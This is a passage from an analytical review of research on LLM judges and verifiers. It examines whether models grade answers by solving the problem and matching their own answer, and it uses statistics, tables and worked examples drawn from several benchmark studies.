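perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the candidate's tokens)

A high value means the verifier assigned the candidate low probability, which the researchers treat as disagreement. On GSM8K, they calculated the value over the whole solution and, separately, over only the digits of the final answer. If disagreement is mostly about the answer, the digits alone should work nearly as well as the whole solution.

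Over eight pairs of models, the average AUC was 0.663 for the whole solution and 0.618 for the digits alone. The researchers also used perplexity to decide which questions to pass to the stronger model, and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this recovered. The average score was 0.682 for the whole solution and 0.665 for the digits. The paper describes random routing as scoring 0, but under its formula random routing scores 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the digits alone keep about 90% of the whole solution's routing benefit and 72% of its AUC benefit.

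Gorbett and Jana conclude that the disagreement signal lies largely in the final answer. The averages partly support this, but the individual pairs vary widely. The whole solution had a higher AUC than the digits in six of the eight pairs, and the AUC for the digits ranged from 0.456 to 0.854.

The result also supports solve-and-match less than it first appears to, because the verifier reads the candidate's reasoning before the final digits, and its predictions for those digits depend on that reasoning. If a solution makes an early mistake and then calculates consistently, the wrong final number may not be surprising. Surprise at the digits therefore isn't the same as a mismatch with an answer the verifier found independently.

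### Predicting a judge's choice from wording

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that judges respond partly to style. The judges saw two solutions to a mathematics problem and decided whether the first, the second, both or neither was correct. The problems came from GSM8K, the harder MATH benchmark and the multiple-choice set AQUA-RAT.

Stephan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts of four judges: Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. One set of classifiers used word frequencies, and the other used only sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb. The classifiers correctly predicted between 69% and 76% of verdicts. The researchers take this as a sign that judges decide largely independently of the reasoning.

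The result does not fully support that conclusion. If a judge answered "both correct" for 60% of pairs, a classifier could predict 60% of its verdicts by always guessing "both correct", without using the wording. A classifier could also infer from the wording which benchmark a problem comes from and roughly how hard it is. Both affect how often the solutions are correct, so this would help it predict verdicts even if the judge checked every step.

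The study's other main finding was that when exactly one solution was correct, judges tended to prefer the one from the model that was better at the benchmark. When the weaker model was right, judges' accuracy was often below 20%. This finding is similarly ambiguous. Stephan and colleagues suggest that better models write more convincingly, but solve-and-match could produce the same pattern, because the judge may fail on the same problems as the stronger model and reach the same wrong answers.

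They also compared each judge's choices with a majority vote among the two candidate answers and the judge's own answer. When the candidates disagree, the one that matches the judge's answer wins the vote, so the vote is solve-and-match applied to pairs. On average, the vote did at least as well as the judge's choice, so reading both solutions gave these judges no advantage over solving the problem and comparing answers. One could separate style from solve-and-match by using the same data to count how often a judge chose the solution that matched its own answer, especially when that answer was wrong.

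## Accuracy on problems the verifier cannot solve

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether judges do worse on problems they cannot solve. Human graders supplied the true labels for both the responses being judged and the judges' own answers.

### Five judges and 200 questions

Forty of Krumdick and colleagues' questions are the mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. They corrected 15 of GPT-4's 40 reference answers to these. The other 160 questions form BFF-Bench, a new benchmark on business and finance. They wrote it with experts in the field, and each question took about an hour. One example starts with a question about how an accounting standard treats short leases, followed by one about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts.

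Six models answered every question, giving 1,200 responses. Analysts with finance degrees graded them with the correct answer in front of them. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the roughly 13% of cases where the analysts reached no consensus or agreed that they were unsure, which left 1,036 responses for single grading. They also built 604 pairs for pairwise grading.

Five of the six models also served as judges. The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, did not reliably follow the required output format. Each judge graded every item five times, reasoning before each verdict, and the majority verdict was final. A judge counts as having solved a question if the analysts marked its own response to that question as correct.

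The table gives each judge's kappa with the analysts, and its 95% interval, for single grading without a reference answer. The shares of solved questions come from the analysts' grades.

| Judge | Questions solved | Kappa, all questions | Kappa, solved | Kappa, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 0.48 ± 0.05 | 0.46 ± 0.06 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.62 ± 0.08 | 0.21 ± 0.06 |
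| Phi-4 | 57% | 0.27 ± 0.05 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 0.25 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.10 | 0.13 ± 0.06 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 42% | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 0.23 ± 0.11 | 0.26 ± 0.08 |

Four of the five judges agreed much less with the analysts on questions the judges had failed to solve, and their intervals for solved and unsolved questions do not overlap. Phi-4 did little better than chance on its unsolved questions. Yi showed no drop, but its agreement was already poor on questions it had solved.

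A judge that solves a question and only compares answers should make no mistakes on the questions it solved, so its kappa should be close to 1. The highest kappa in the column for solved questions is 0.62, which is a problem for the pure form of solve-and-match. Some of the shortfall may come from the labels, because a response with the right final answer still counted as wrong if any other part was wrong. A judge that answered correctly once may also fail when it solves the question again while grading. But these explanations would have to account for a great many errors.

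### The share of correct responses

The share of correct responses affects kappa, and it is almost certainly higher on questions the judge solved. Questions that one model can answer tend to be easier for the others too. The judge also grades its own response, which is correct on every question it solved and wrong on every other question.

The results table doesn't give the share of correct responses in each group, which can affect kappa even if the judge behaves the same way in both. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 60% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.53 when 70% of responses are correct, 0.40 when 30% are, and 0.20 when only 10% are. A judge with the same acceptance and rejection rates in both groups could therefore show a drop in kappa as large as GPT-4o's, but only if very few responses to the unsolved questions were correct.

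Pairwise grading avoids this problem, because every pair contains one correct and one wrong response. The drop is still there for most judges:

| Judge | Pairwise kappa, solved | Pairwise kappa, unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.11 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 ± 0.08 | 0.22 ± 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 ± 0.10 | 0.16 ± 0.06 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 ± 0.15 | 0.10 ± 0.06 |

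Yi does show a drop here, and Qwen is now the exception. Neither exception is strong evidence, since both judges agreed weakly with the analysts throughout. A second reason to think the drop is real is that agreement on the unsolved questions rose to about the level on the solved ones when the prompt included a correct human-written reference. The responses were the same with and without the reference, so the share of correct responses cannot have caused the lower kappa.

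The pairs don't rule out a preference for the judge's own writing. On average, the judges accepted wrong responses more often when they had written them. Such a preference would help a judge on solved questions and hurt it on unsolved ones, even if the judge never worked out an answer while grading. Removing each judge's own responses from both groups would show how much the preference contributes.

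Another odd feature of the single-grading table is that GPT-4o and Yi have higher kappas overall than on either group of questions. This can happen when a judge recognises which questions are easy and accepts more of the responses to them, even if it can't tell correct from wrong responses to the same question.

### Holding the candidate's correctness fixed

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tried to control statistically for the candidate's correctness. They tested 11 judges from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families on answers by Ministral 8B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Their main results cover 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 100 GSM8K problems and 100 writing tasks from MT-Bench.

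They first compared solved and unsolved questions using the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted candidates that are correct (precision) with the TPR (also called recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

On MMLU-Pro, the judges' F1 scores were between 86% and 91% on questions they had solved, and between 33% and 55% on those they had not.

This large gap may be misleading because F1 is even less suited to the comparison than kappa. A judge that accepts every candidate has an F1 of 89% if 80% of candidates are correct and 33% if 20% are. These shares are hypothetical, but the resulting scores are very close to those of Llama 3.1 405B on solved and unsolved MMLU-Pro questions. All 11 judges leaned towards accepting. On MMLU-Pro, the share of candidates they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

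A judge with this leaning is usually right about correct candidates and often wrong about wrong ones. Because solved questions have more correct candidates, it will do better on them whether or not it uses its own answer. Lin and colleagues therefore recorded three yes-or-no facts for each candidate:

- G: the judge answers the question correctly when it works alone.
- J: the judge's verdict on the candidate is right.
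- A: the candidate is correct.

They then calculated the correlation between G and J with the linear influence of A removed:

partial correlation = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

Here r_GJ is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and the other two terms are defined the same way. Suppose solving and judging have a correlation of 0.40, and each has a correlation of 0.50 with the candidate's correctness. The partial correlation is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, so half of the apparent link came from the candidates.

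The measured values were below 0.3 for 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and none exceeded 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, which has by far the most questions, they ranged from 0.13 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.29 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GSM8K they ranged from 0.06 to 0.38, but the stronger judges solved nearly all of those problems, so the values for those judges are based on only a few failures.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to solve. I think this is too strong, because the correlation they measure would be below 1 even for a judge that only compared each candidate with its own answer. Such a judge would still correctly reject many wrong candidates on questions it failed to solve.

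Suppose a judge solves 75% of questions and accepts only candidates that match its own answer, and that candidates are correct on 70% of the questions it solves and 20% of the rest. The partial correlation is 0.64 if 30% of the wrong candidates on unsolved questions match the judge's answer, and 0.55 if none do. When Lin and colleagues put each judge's own answer in the prompt as a reference, the MMLU-Pro values rose to between 0.41 and 0.59. By comparison, a correlation of 0.13 to 0.29 is weak but not negligible, and would fit judges that use their own answers for some verdicts.

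There is more direct evidence that the judges did not always use their own solutions. When a judge has solved a question correctly, solve-and-match should reject every wrong candidate, but Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% on such candidates in MMLU-Pro. The paper calls this score F1 in one place and accuracy in another. Under either metric, the two judges accepted at least about 40% of these wrong candidates.

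A single partial correlation also combines correct and wrong candidates, which hides the contrast that matters most for solve-and-match. Solving and judging should correlate perfectly among correct candidates but much more weakly among wrong ones. Separate correlations would test this, but they would not control for question difficulty.

### Difficulty and the two error rates

To study difficulty, Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems in each of their three domains into four equal groups by how often the 15 models solved them, then calculated TPR and TNR for each group. As problems got easier, verifiers accepted a steadily larger share of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend.

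The pattern held across model families and in all three domains. It also held when Zhou and colleagues calculated the rates separately for each problem, which prevents problems with many wrong solutions from dominating. The TPR also varied less among easy problems. They report the same trends for a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and for different verification prompts.

Under solve-and-match, both the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate should rise as problems get easier, but only the TPR does. A verifier that solves an easy problem in 95% of attempts should also reject at least 95% of the wrong solutions to it.

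One possible explanation is that verifiers are more lenient on easy problems. This would raise the TPR and lower the TNR, and could cancel out the improvement from better solving. In a 2026 reanalysis of published verdicts by eight LLM judges on GPQA questions, Iyengar found that question difficulty correlated with both the TPR (0.54) and the false positive rate (0.65). Iyengar doesn't state the direction, but describes the same relationship in a software-patch verifier that is more lenient on easy issues. If the GPQA judges behaved the same way, they accepted more correct answers and more wrong answers on easier questions. Solve-and-match predicts that they should accept fewer wrong answers on those questions.

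The two reasoning models in Zhou and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, which write a long chain of reasoning before the verdict, behaved differently from the other models. As problems got easier, they accepted more of the correct solutions and rejected more of the wrong ones in all three domains. Solve-and-match predicts both trends.

A long chain of reasoning leaves room to solve the whole problem, which GPT-4o's short explanations usually did not, so these models may have followed solve-and-match more closely. They may also have checked the steps more thoroughly, since thorough checking works better on easier problems too. The two rates fit both explanations, but they suggest that the flat TNR is a feature of verifiers that reason briefly. Much of the evidence comes from such verifiers.

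### Hard, medium and easy problems

In Zhou and colleagues' study, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, and the relationship was nearly linear when averaged over all problems. The relationship changed when they separated the problems by difficulty.

On medium problems, which the 15 models solved in 40 to 50% of attempts, the relationship between a model's solving rate and its balanced accuracy as a verifier was still linear, with correlations above 0.9. On hard problems, solved in 10 to 30% of attempts, better solvers were only slightly better verifiers. In mathematics, balanced accuracy rose with solving rate at first and then levelled off, while in the other two domains it stayed flat.

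Zhou and colleagues explain the plateau by saying that even the best verifiers do not solve enough of the hard problems to judge them reliably, but their own example does not fully support this. On mathematics problems that the models solved in 20 to 30% of attempts, Qwen3-32B had a solving rate of about 0.6 and Qwen2.5-72B about 0.4, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 0.7.

If Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B both used solve-and-match, they would score the same only if their wrong answers matched the candidate's at very different rates. With a solving rate of 0.4, Qwen2.5-72B could reach a balanced accuracy of at most 0.7, and only if its wrong answers never matched the candidate's. Qwen3-32B could have scored up to 0.8, so it would score 0.7 only if its wrong answers matched about half the time. Better solvers may share more errors with the candidates they judge, but a difference this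 large seems unlikely. More plausibly, at least one of the two verifiers did not rely on its own answer alone.

Easy problems give clearer evidence against pure solve-and-match. On mathematics problems that the models solved in at least 90% of attempts, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had solving rates of nearly 1. Solve-and-match would give both a balanced accuracy close to 1, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to subtle mistakes in well-written solutions, which a verifier can miss even when it can solve the problem.

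If that explanation is right, the verifier followed the candidate's reasoning rather than comparing the final answer with its own. Being able to solve a problem may be necessary for judging hard solutions well, but it is evidently not enough to judge easy ones well.

### Olympiad proofs in early 2025

The studies so far mostly use questions with a definite answer. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many of these require a proof, so a verifier has no final answer to match and has to follow the argument.

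The five models could solve almost none of the problems, which came from the 2009 to 2023 shortlists. Seven evaluators, all with olympiad medals or doctoral-level training, graded the solutions. The best model, DeepSeek R1, produced a fully correct solution 3.8% of the time.

Mahdavi and colleagues then asked the models to judge solutions. For each problem that a model had solved wrongly, they collected a correct solution from the website Art of Problem Solving. The wrong solutions contained obvious flaws, such as proving a general claim from a few examples or citing a theorem that doesn't exist. In a second test, the models saw one correct and one wrong solution and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed half the time.

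| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct choice from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 48% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 52% | 50% | 49% |
| o1 | 31% | 39% | 50% |
| o1-mini | 36% | 45% | 46% |
| o3-mini | 26% | 31% | 52% |

None of the models could usefully tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones, and three of them accepted wrong solutions more often. Solve-and-match can't be the whole reason, because a proof has no final answer to compare. On problems it can't solve, a verifier can therefore fail for other reasons too, including an inability to check the steps.

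The design probably made the models look somewhat worse than they were. People wrote the correct solutions and models wrote the wrong ones, so the two sets also differed in style. Contributors to a mathematics forum often leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in. A model might reject such a solution as incomplete and accept a wrong one that reads more like its own work. Using model-written solutions of both kinds would have avoided this, but the models had produced very few correct ones.

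The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the percentages are not estimates for current verifiers. Later results are mixed. Models recognised some of their own wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*, but Claude Sonnet did no better than chance on the research-level mathematics in *Competence, Not Accuracy*. Neither paper repeats the olympiad test, but the second result suggests that stronger models still have trouble when the questions are hard enough for them.

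### Grading stronger models

An overall agreement score can hide a judge's poor grading on questions it can't solve. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's overall kappa of 0.48 fairly describes its grading on the 70% of questions it could solve, but its kappa on the remaining 30% was less than half as high. The more questions a judge can solve, the less the others affect its overall score, so it can look reliable on a benchmark even when its verdicts on the hardest questions are of little use.

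Krumdick and colleagues point out that a weak judge is of limited use for grading a stronger model, because the judge is least reliable on the questions that only the stronger model can answer. They did not measure how this affects rankings, but the effect is easy to calculate for a hypothetical case.

Suppose a judge can solve 60% of the questions on a benchmark. Model X answers only those questions correctly, and model Y answers those and another 20% correctly. On questions the judge can solve, it accepts 95% of correct answers. On the others, it accepts 40% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The judge would score X at 69% and Y at 71%, so Y's true lead of 20 points shrinks to 2.

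With pure solve-and-match, the ranking would reverse. The judge would accept every correct answer to the questions it can solve and reject every correct answer to the rest. If it still accepted 30% of wrong answers because they matched its own, X would score 72% and Y 66%. Y is the better model, but it would lose points for correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong.

The same weakness limits how much a verifier can help a model choose among its own attempts. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 solutions per problem, kept those the verifier accepted, and measured how much the share of correct solutions rose. On hard mathematics problems the gain was 10 percentage points or less, whether the verifier was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The gain was just as small on easy problems, but most solutions to those were already correct.

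## Whether better solvers are better verifiers

Models that solve more problems usually judge more solutions correctly too. This would happen if every verifier used solve-and-match, but also if larger models were better at most things.

### The same questions, solved and judged

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, compared solving and verifying on one set of questions, taken from existing benchmarks of college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming-contest problems. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and they kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This gave them 350 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong response to the same question.

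GPT-4o wrote both responses, so a judge can't succeed by recognising the better model's style, as the judges in Stephan and colleagues' study may have done. It can't use length either, because correct responses average 562 tokens and wrong ones 561.

Judges saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as an error. A judge that flipped a coin each time would therefore pick the correct response in both orders only 25% of the time, not the 50% that the paper gives as the score for random guessing. Guessing would score 50% only if the judge picked the same response in both orders.

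Four of the models also answered the questions themselves. Each cell gives the percentage solved, then the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 / 51 | 53 / 54 | 59 / 75 | 74 / 60 | 55 / 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61 / 62 | 62 / 66 | 61 / 66 | 88 / 64 | 65 / 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 / 56 | 63 / 54 | 68 / 70 | 67 / 50 | 58 / 57 |
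| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 / 49 | 43 / 43 | 38 / 64 | 64 / 26 | 40 / 47 |

The published table has Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics the other way round. This looks like a mistake, because the percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions only when the two scores are swapped.

Tan and colleagues conclude from the overall scores that judging and solving ability are highly correlated. But their prompt told the judge to write its own answer first and use it as a reference, so the prompt partly accounts for any judging by comparison with that answer. Similar average scores also don't show that a model solved and judged the same questions correctly.

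The separate categories are more informative. A judge that uses solve-and-match picks the response in a pair that agrees with its own answer, so it should judge the pair correctly whenever it solves the problem. In coding, all four models fell well short of this minimum. Claude solved 37 of the 42 problems but judged only 27 of the pairs correctly.

Tan and colleagues suggest that code is harder to evaluate. A likely reason is that a judge has no simple answer to match. Two correct programs can look entirely different, and changing a single symbol in a correct program can make it fail. Even a judge that has written its own correct program has to work out what the two candidates would do when run.

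In mathematics, the models did better as judges than as solvers, most clearly Gemini, which solved 21 of the 56 problems but judged 36 pairs correctly. Solve-and-match can account for some of this gap, because a judge can still guess when its answer matches neither response. But even if half of those guesses were right in both orders, Gemini's wrong answers could have matched the wrong response in at most 5 pairs for it to reach 36. More probably, reading two worked solutions helped Gemini, either by exposing an error or by supplying a step it would have missed.

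The coding result may not hold for models that reason at length. In a later version of the table, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting judged all 42 coding pairs correctly and 81% of pairs overall. The paper doesn't report how well the model solves the problems itself, so the size of any remaining gap between solving and judging is unknown.

Some of the judges probably couldn't solve many of the questions. A reward model outputs a quality score instead of a written verdict, and one built on Llama 3.1 8B preferred the correct response in 62% of pairs. As judges, GPT-4o scored 57% and Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 41%. The comparison gives the reward model an edge because it scores each response separately, so its preference can't change with their order. Its lead also disappeared in coding, where it scored exactly 50%. Still, training had evidently given it some ability to tell right responses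 from wrong ones without writing a solution.

### Correlations across eleven models

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger set of eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own response with one from another model and gave a verdict without written reasoning. The other responses came from seven models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The paper measured judging accuracy only on pairs in which exactly one response was correct.

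| Benchmark | Correlation between task accuracy and judging accuracy |
|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 0.795 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 0.708 |
| MBPP+ (short Python programs) | 0.899 |

Eleven models give only a rough estimate. The usual 95% interval for the MMLU figure runs from about 0.19 to 0.92, and even that treats five sizes of Qwen2.5 as unrelated models. The differences between the three benchmarks therefore mean little.

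The high correlation for coding is consistent with the coding gap that Tan and colleagues found. A correlation measures how closely the two abilities rise together, not whether they are equal. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower at judging than at solving, the correlation would be 1.

General ability could produce all three correlations. Larger models tend to know more and read more carefully, and they may be less affected by the order of the responses. Chen and colleagues treated contradictory verdicts as a tie, which counts as an error, so consistency alone raises a judge's score. None of these advantages requires the judge to work out an answer. A verifier that only inspected steps would presumably also improve with size.

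The study's design adds another explanation for the correlation, because one of the two responses is always the judge's own. Suppose a judge always picks its own response, and the other model is right on a random half of the questions. If the judge solves 80% of the questions, it alone is right on 40% of them and the other model alone is right on 10%. Among pairs with exactly one right response, the judge therefore picks correctly 80% of the time. A judge that solves 40% would score 40%. The correlation would be perfect even though no judge had read either response. The judges in the study did not always pick their own responses, but any preference for them would raise the correlation.

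The solved-unsolved split described earlier is better evidence on this point, since it compares a model with itself and so keeps general ability constant.

### Proofs with no answer to match

If solve-and-match caused the correlation between models, the correlation should disappear on tasks that have no final answer to compare. *Hard2Verify* (October 2025) is close to such a test, because 78.5% of its solutions are to open-ended problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Annotators with mathematical training spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and judged 58% of them correct.

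The table shows how accurately some of the verifiers judged correct and wrong steps.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

Here too, according to the paper, the verifiers rank roughly by their ability to solve very hard mathematics, although most problems had no short answer to match. The paper also suggests that verification may require some minimum solving ability.

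The errors are also the opposite of those solve-and-match would produce. A weak solver that compares open-ended answers with its own should reject nearly everything, correct or not, but the weak verifiers in this study accepted nearly everything. A correlation between solving and verifying can evidently arise without solve-and-match, so a correlation elsewhere is poor evidence for it. However, the prompt required a verdict on every step, which steers a model towards inspecting steps. The same models might behave differently when asked for a single verdict on a short answer.

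The paper bases its argument that verifying is easier than solving on the self-verification result described earlier, in which verification accuracy exceeded the share of steps written correctly for nearly every problem. But a verifier needs little skill to exceed that share, since approving every step would already match it. Llama 3.3 70B misses 90% of the wrong steps in the benchmark, yet it labels about 61% of all steps correctly, more than the 58% that the generators wrote correctly.

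The labelling rule widens the gap further, because it counts any step that builds on an earlier error as wrong. Suppose the fourth of ten steps contains a mistake and the later steps depend on it. The solver has written three correct steps. A verifier that notices the mistake can label all ten steps correctly by accepting the first three and rejecting the rest, so finding one error gives it seven correct labels.

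Verdicts on whole solutions are a stricter measure. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. GPT-5 accepted 86% of those and rejected 94% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. When prompted to find the first wrong step, it did so in 63% of the flawed solutions. These results show real skill at checking, but they combine solutions by all three generators, so they don't show how well GPT-5 judges solutions to problems it failed to solve.

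### Rules for clinical reasoning

A verifier that knows the rules sound reasoning must follow might also be able to check an answer without solving the problem. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a system that decides whether a clinical text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. A solver applies rules written for the type of question, a verifier checks the solver's facts and its use of the rules, and a final stage revises the answer if necessary.

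In one example, the text reports only a few mild side effects, and the statement claims that the drug was effective and well tolerated. The rules require a comparison to show that a drug had an effect. Reasoning that accepts the statement without a comparison is therefore invalid, and a verifier can object to it for that reason.

Jullien and colleagues used 80 questions and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They counted a verifier as correct if it flagged the reasoning behind a wrong answer or approved the reasoning behind a right one. They report that verifier accuracy often exceeded solver accuracy, and conclude that models recognise invalid reasoning more reliably than they produce valid reasoning.

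Their tables do not support this. In all 32 combinations of model, question type and setting, the verifier's accuracy is identical to the solver's accuracy before revision, which is the score a verifier would get by approving every answer. The final stage changed some answers, so the verifiers probably did flag some, and the tables may report the wrong quantity.

Verifier accuracy is higher than solver accuracy only when the solver is scored on its revised answers, which were often worse than the originals. On questions about risk, with the question type supplied, DeepSeek R1 had a verifier accuracy of 100% and a final accuracy of 50%, but its answers were 100% correct before revision. The gap arose because revision made correct answers wrong, not because the model could check answers to questions it couldn't solve.

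Checking an answer isn't necessarily easier than solving the problem, even for a verifier that knows the rules. In the side-effects example, a verifier that notices the missing comparison has also found the right answer, which is that the text doesn't settle whether the statement is true.

### Facts that a model recognises but cannot recall

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that checking a factual answer doesn't always take essentially the same knowledge as producing it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* lists factual recall among the tasks where it does. A factual answer seems hard to check without solving the question, because it comes with no working to inspect.

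Researchers trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that something called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text stated each fact in several wordings but contained no questions. As training went on, the researchers tested whether the models could supply the correct answer, confirm it, and reject a wrong one. In every model family, verification improved before the ability to supply answers. For a time, models could verify facts well above chance but almost never produced them. In most models, further training then closed this gap.

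The researchers looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at its low reasoning setting produced the correct score 50% of the time. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time.

Under the solve-and-match formula, a verifier with p = 0.5 should accept the correct score 50% of the time, and its balanced accuracy can't exceed 0.75. GPT 5.4's measured balanced accuracy was 0.84. It judged one correct and one altered score for each game, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets of games can't explain the excess. Of the results so far, this is the clearest case of a verifier doing better than its own answers would allow.

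The verifier may still have used part of an answer. Producing a game's final score requires both teams' numbers, but someone who remembers only that the home team scored 98 can reject many wrong scores and has some reason to accept the right one. The formula doesn't cover comparisons with only part of the verifier's own answer.

The advantage appears only for facts that are moderately common in the training data. A model can neither produce nor recognise a fact that is too rare, and it can do both when the fact is common enough. For GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, both abilities tended to be high for events that were more recent or more widely reported. More reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often the models produced the right answer or to their overall accuracy as verifiers, as one would expect if recognition depends on stored associations rather than on reasoning.

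This kind of recognition can fail because a wrong answer can also be familiar. After Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed fact, the models produced the new answer but accepted the old one as correct too. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a similar mistake with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the chart position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

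The choice of wrong answers therefore matters. The basketball test used altered scores, whereas verifiers in practice often judge plausible mistakes made by another model. Gorbett and Jana tested small verifiers on real model errors in trivia questions, and their immediate verdicts were barely better than chance. Those verifiers were older and gave no reasoning, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the basketball figures may not apply to real grading.

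### What makes checking easier than solving

Some answers can be substituted back into the problem. Suppose a problem asks for a solution of

x³ − 4x² − 11x + 30 = 0

and the candidate's answer is 5. Substituting it gives 125 − 100 − 55 + 30 = 0, so the answer is correct. A verifier that tried to solve the equation and arrived at 6 would reject the candidate under solve-and-match, but the substitution settles the matter in one line. It also exposes a wrong answer such as 4, which gives −14.

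Substitution is a weaker check if the question is changed slightly to ask for the largest solution. An answer of 2 passes, because 8 − 16 − 22 + 30 = 0, but it is wrong. To confirm that 5 is the largest, the verifier has to divide the equation by x − 5 and solve the remaining quadratic, x² + x − 6 = 0. This is easier than solving the original equation from scratch, but the verifier still has to do some of the solving itself.

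Anyone can fully check a filled Sudoku grid by confirming that it repeats no digit in a row, column or box and keeps the given digits. In 3SAT, a standard logic problem, the solver must set true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds, and a proposed setting is just as easy to check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that verifiers did well relative to solvers on both tasks. The same was true of GSM8K and the AIME competition problems, though the AIME result may partly reflect similar problems in the models' training.

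A setting that satisfies all the conditions is a certificate, an easily checked proof that an answer is right or wrong. Certificates often exist for only one of the possible answers. If a candidate claims that no setting works, the verifier has no known kind of short proof that it could always ask for. Similarly, an input on which a program fails proves the program wrong, but passing a few tests doesn't prove it right. In pairs like those of Tan and colleagues, nobody supplies the failing input, so the judge has to find it.

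An easy check also helps only if the verifier uses it. Matrix multiplication has had a shortcut for checking since the 1970s, although *When Does Verification Pay Off?* lists it among the tasks without one. To test whether C is the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random column x of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times x. For ten-by-ten matrices, each round takes at most 300 multiplications instead of 1,000 and has at least a 50% chance of catching a wrong product. If the models tested had used this check, matrix products might have looked much easier to verify.

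When a candidate includes its reasoning, a visible local error can also be enough to reject it. A verifier can reject the step 7 × 8 = 54 without having the problem's correct answer. Omissions are harder to catch because this requires knowing what a complete argument would contain, which is much closer to solving the problem. In one *Hard2Verify* solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step, while the human annotators noticed the missing case.

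One could test whether verifiers use these checks by posing the same equations in two forms, one asking for any solution and the other for the largest. Substitution is a full check only in the first form, because it can't show that a solution is the largest. When a verifier fails to solve the equations itself, it should accept far more correct candidates in the first form than in the second if it uses substitution, but reject them in both if it relies on its own answer.

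## Wrong answers that the verifier and the generator share

Solve-and-match accepts a wrong candidate when the verifier has made the same mistake, as with the sign slip in the triangle example. The rate of these false acceptances depends on how often two models reach the same wrong answer, which is s in the earlier formula.

### How often two models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared every pair of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same option.

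| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 13% | 42% |

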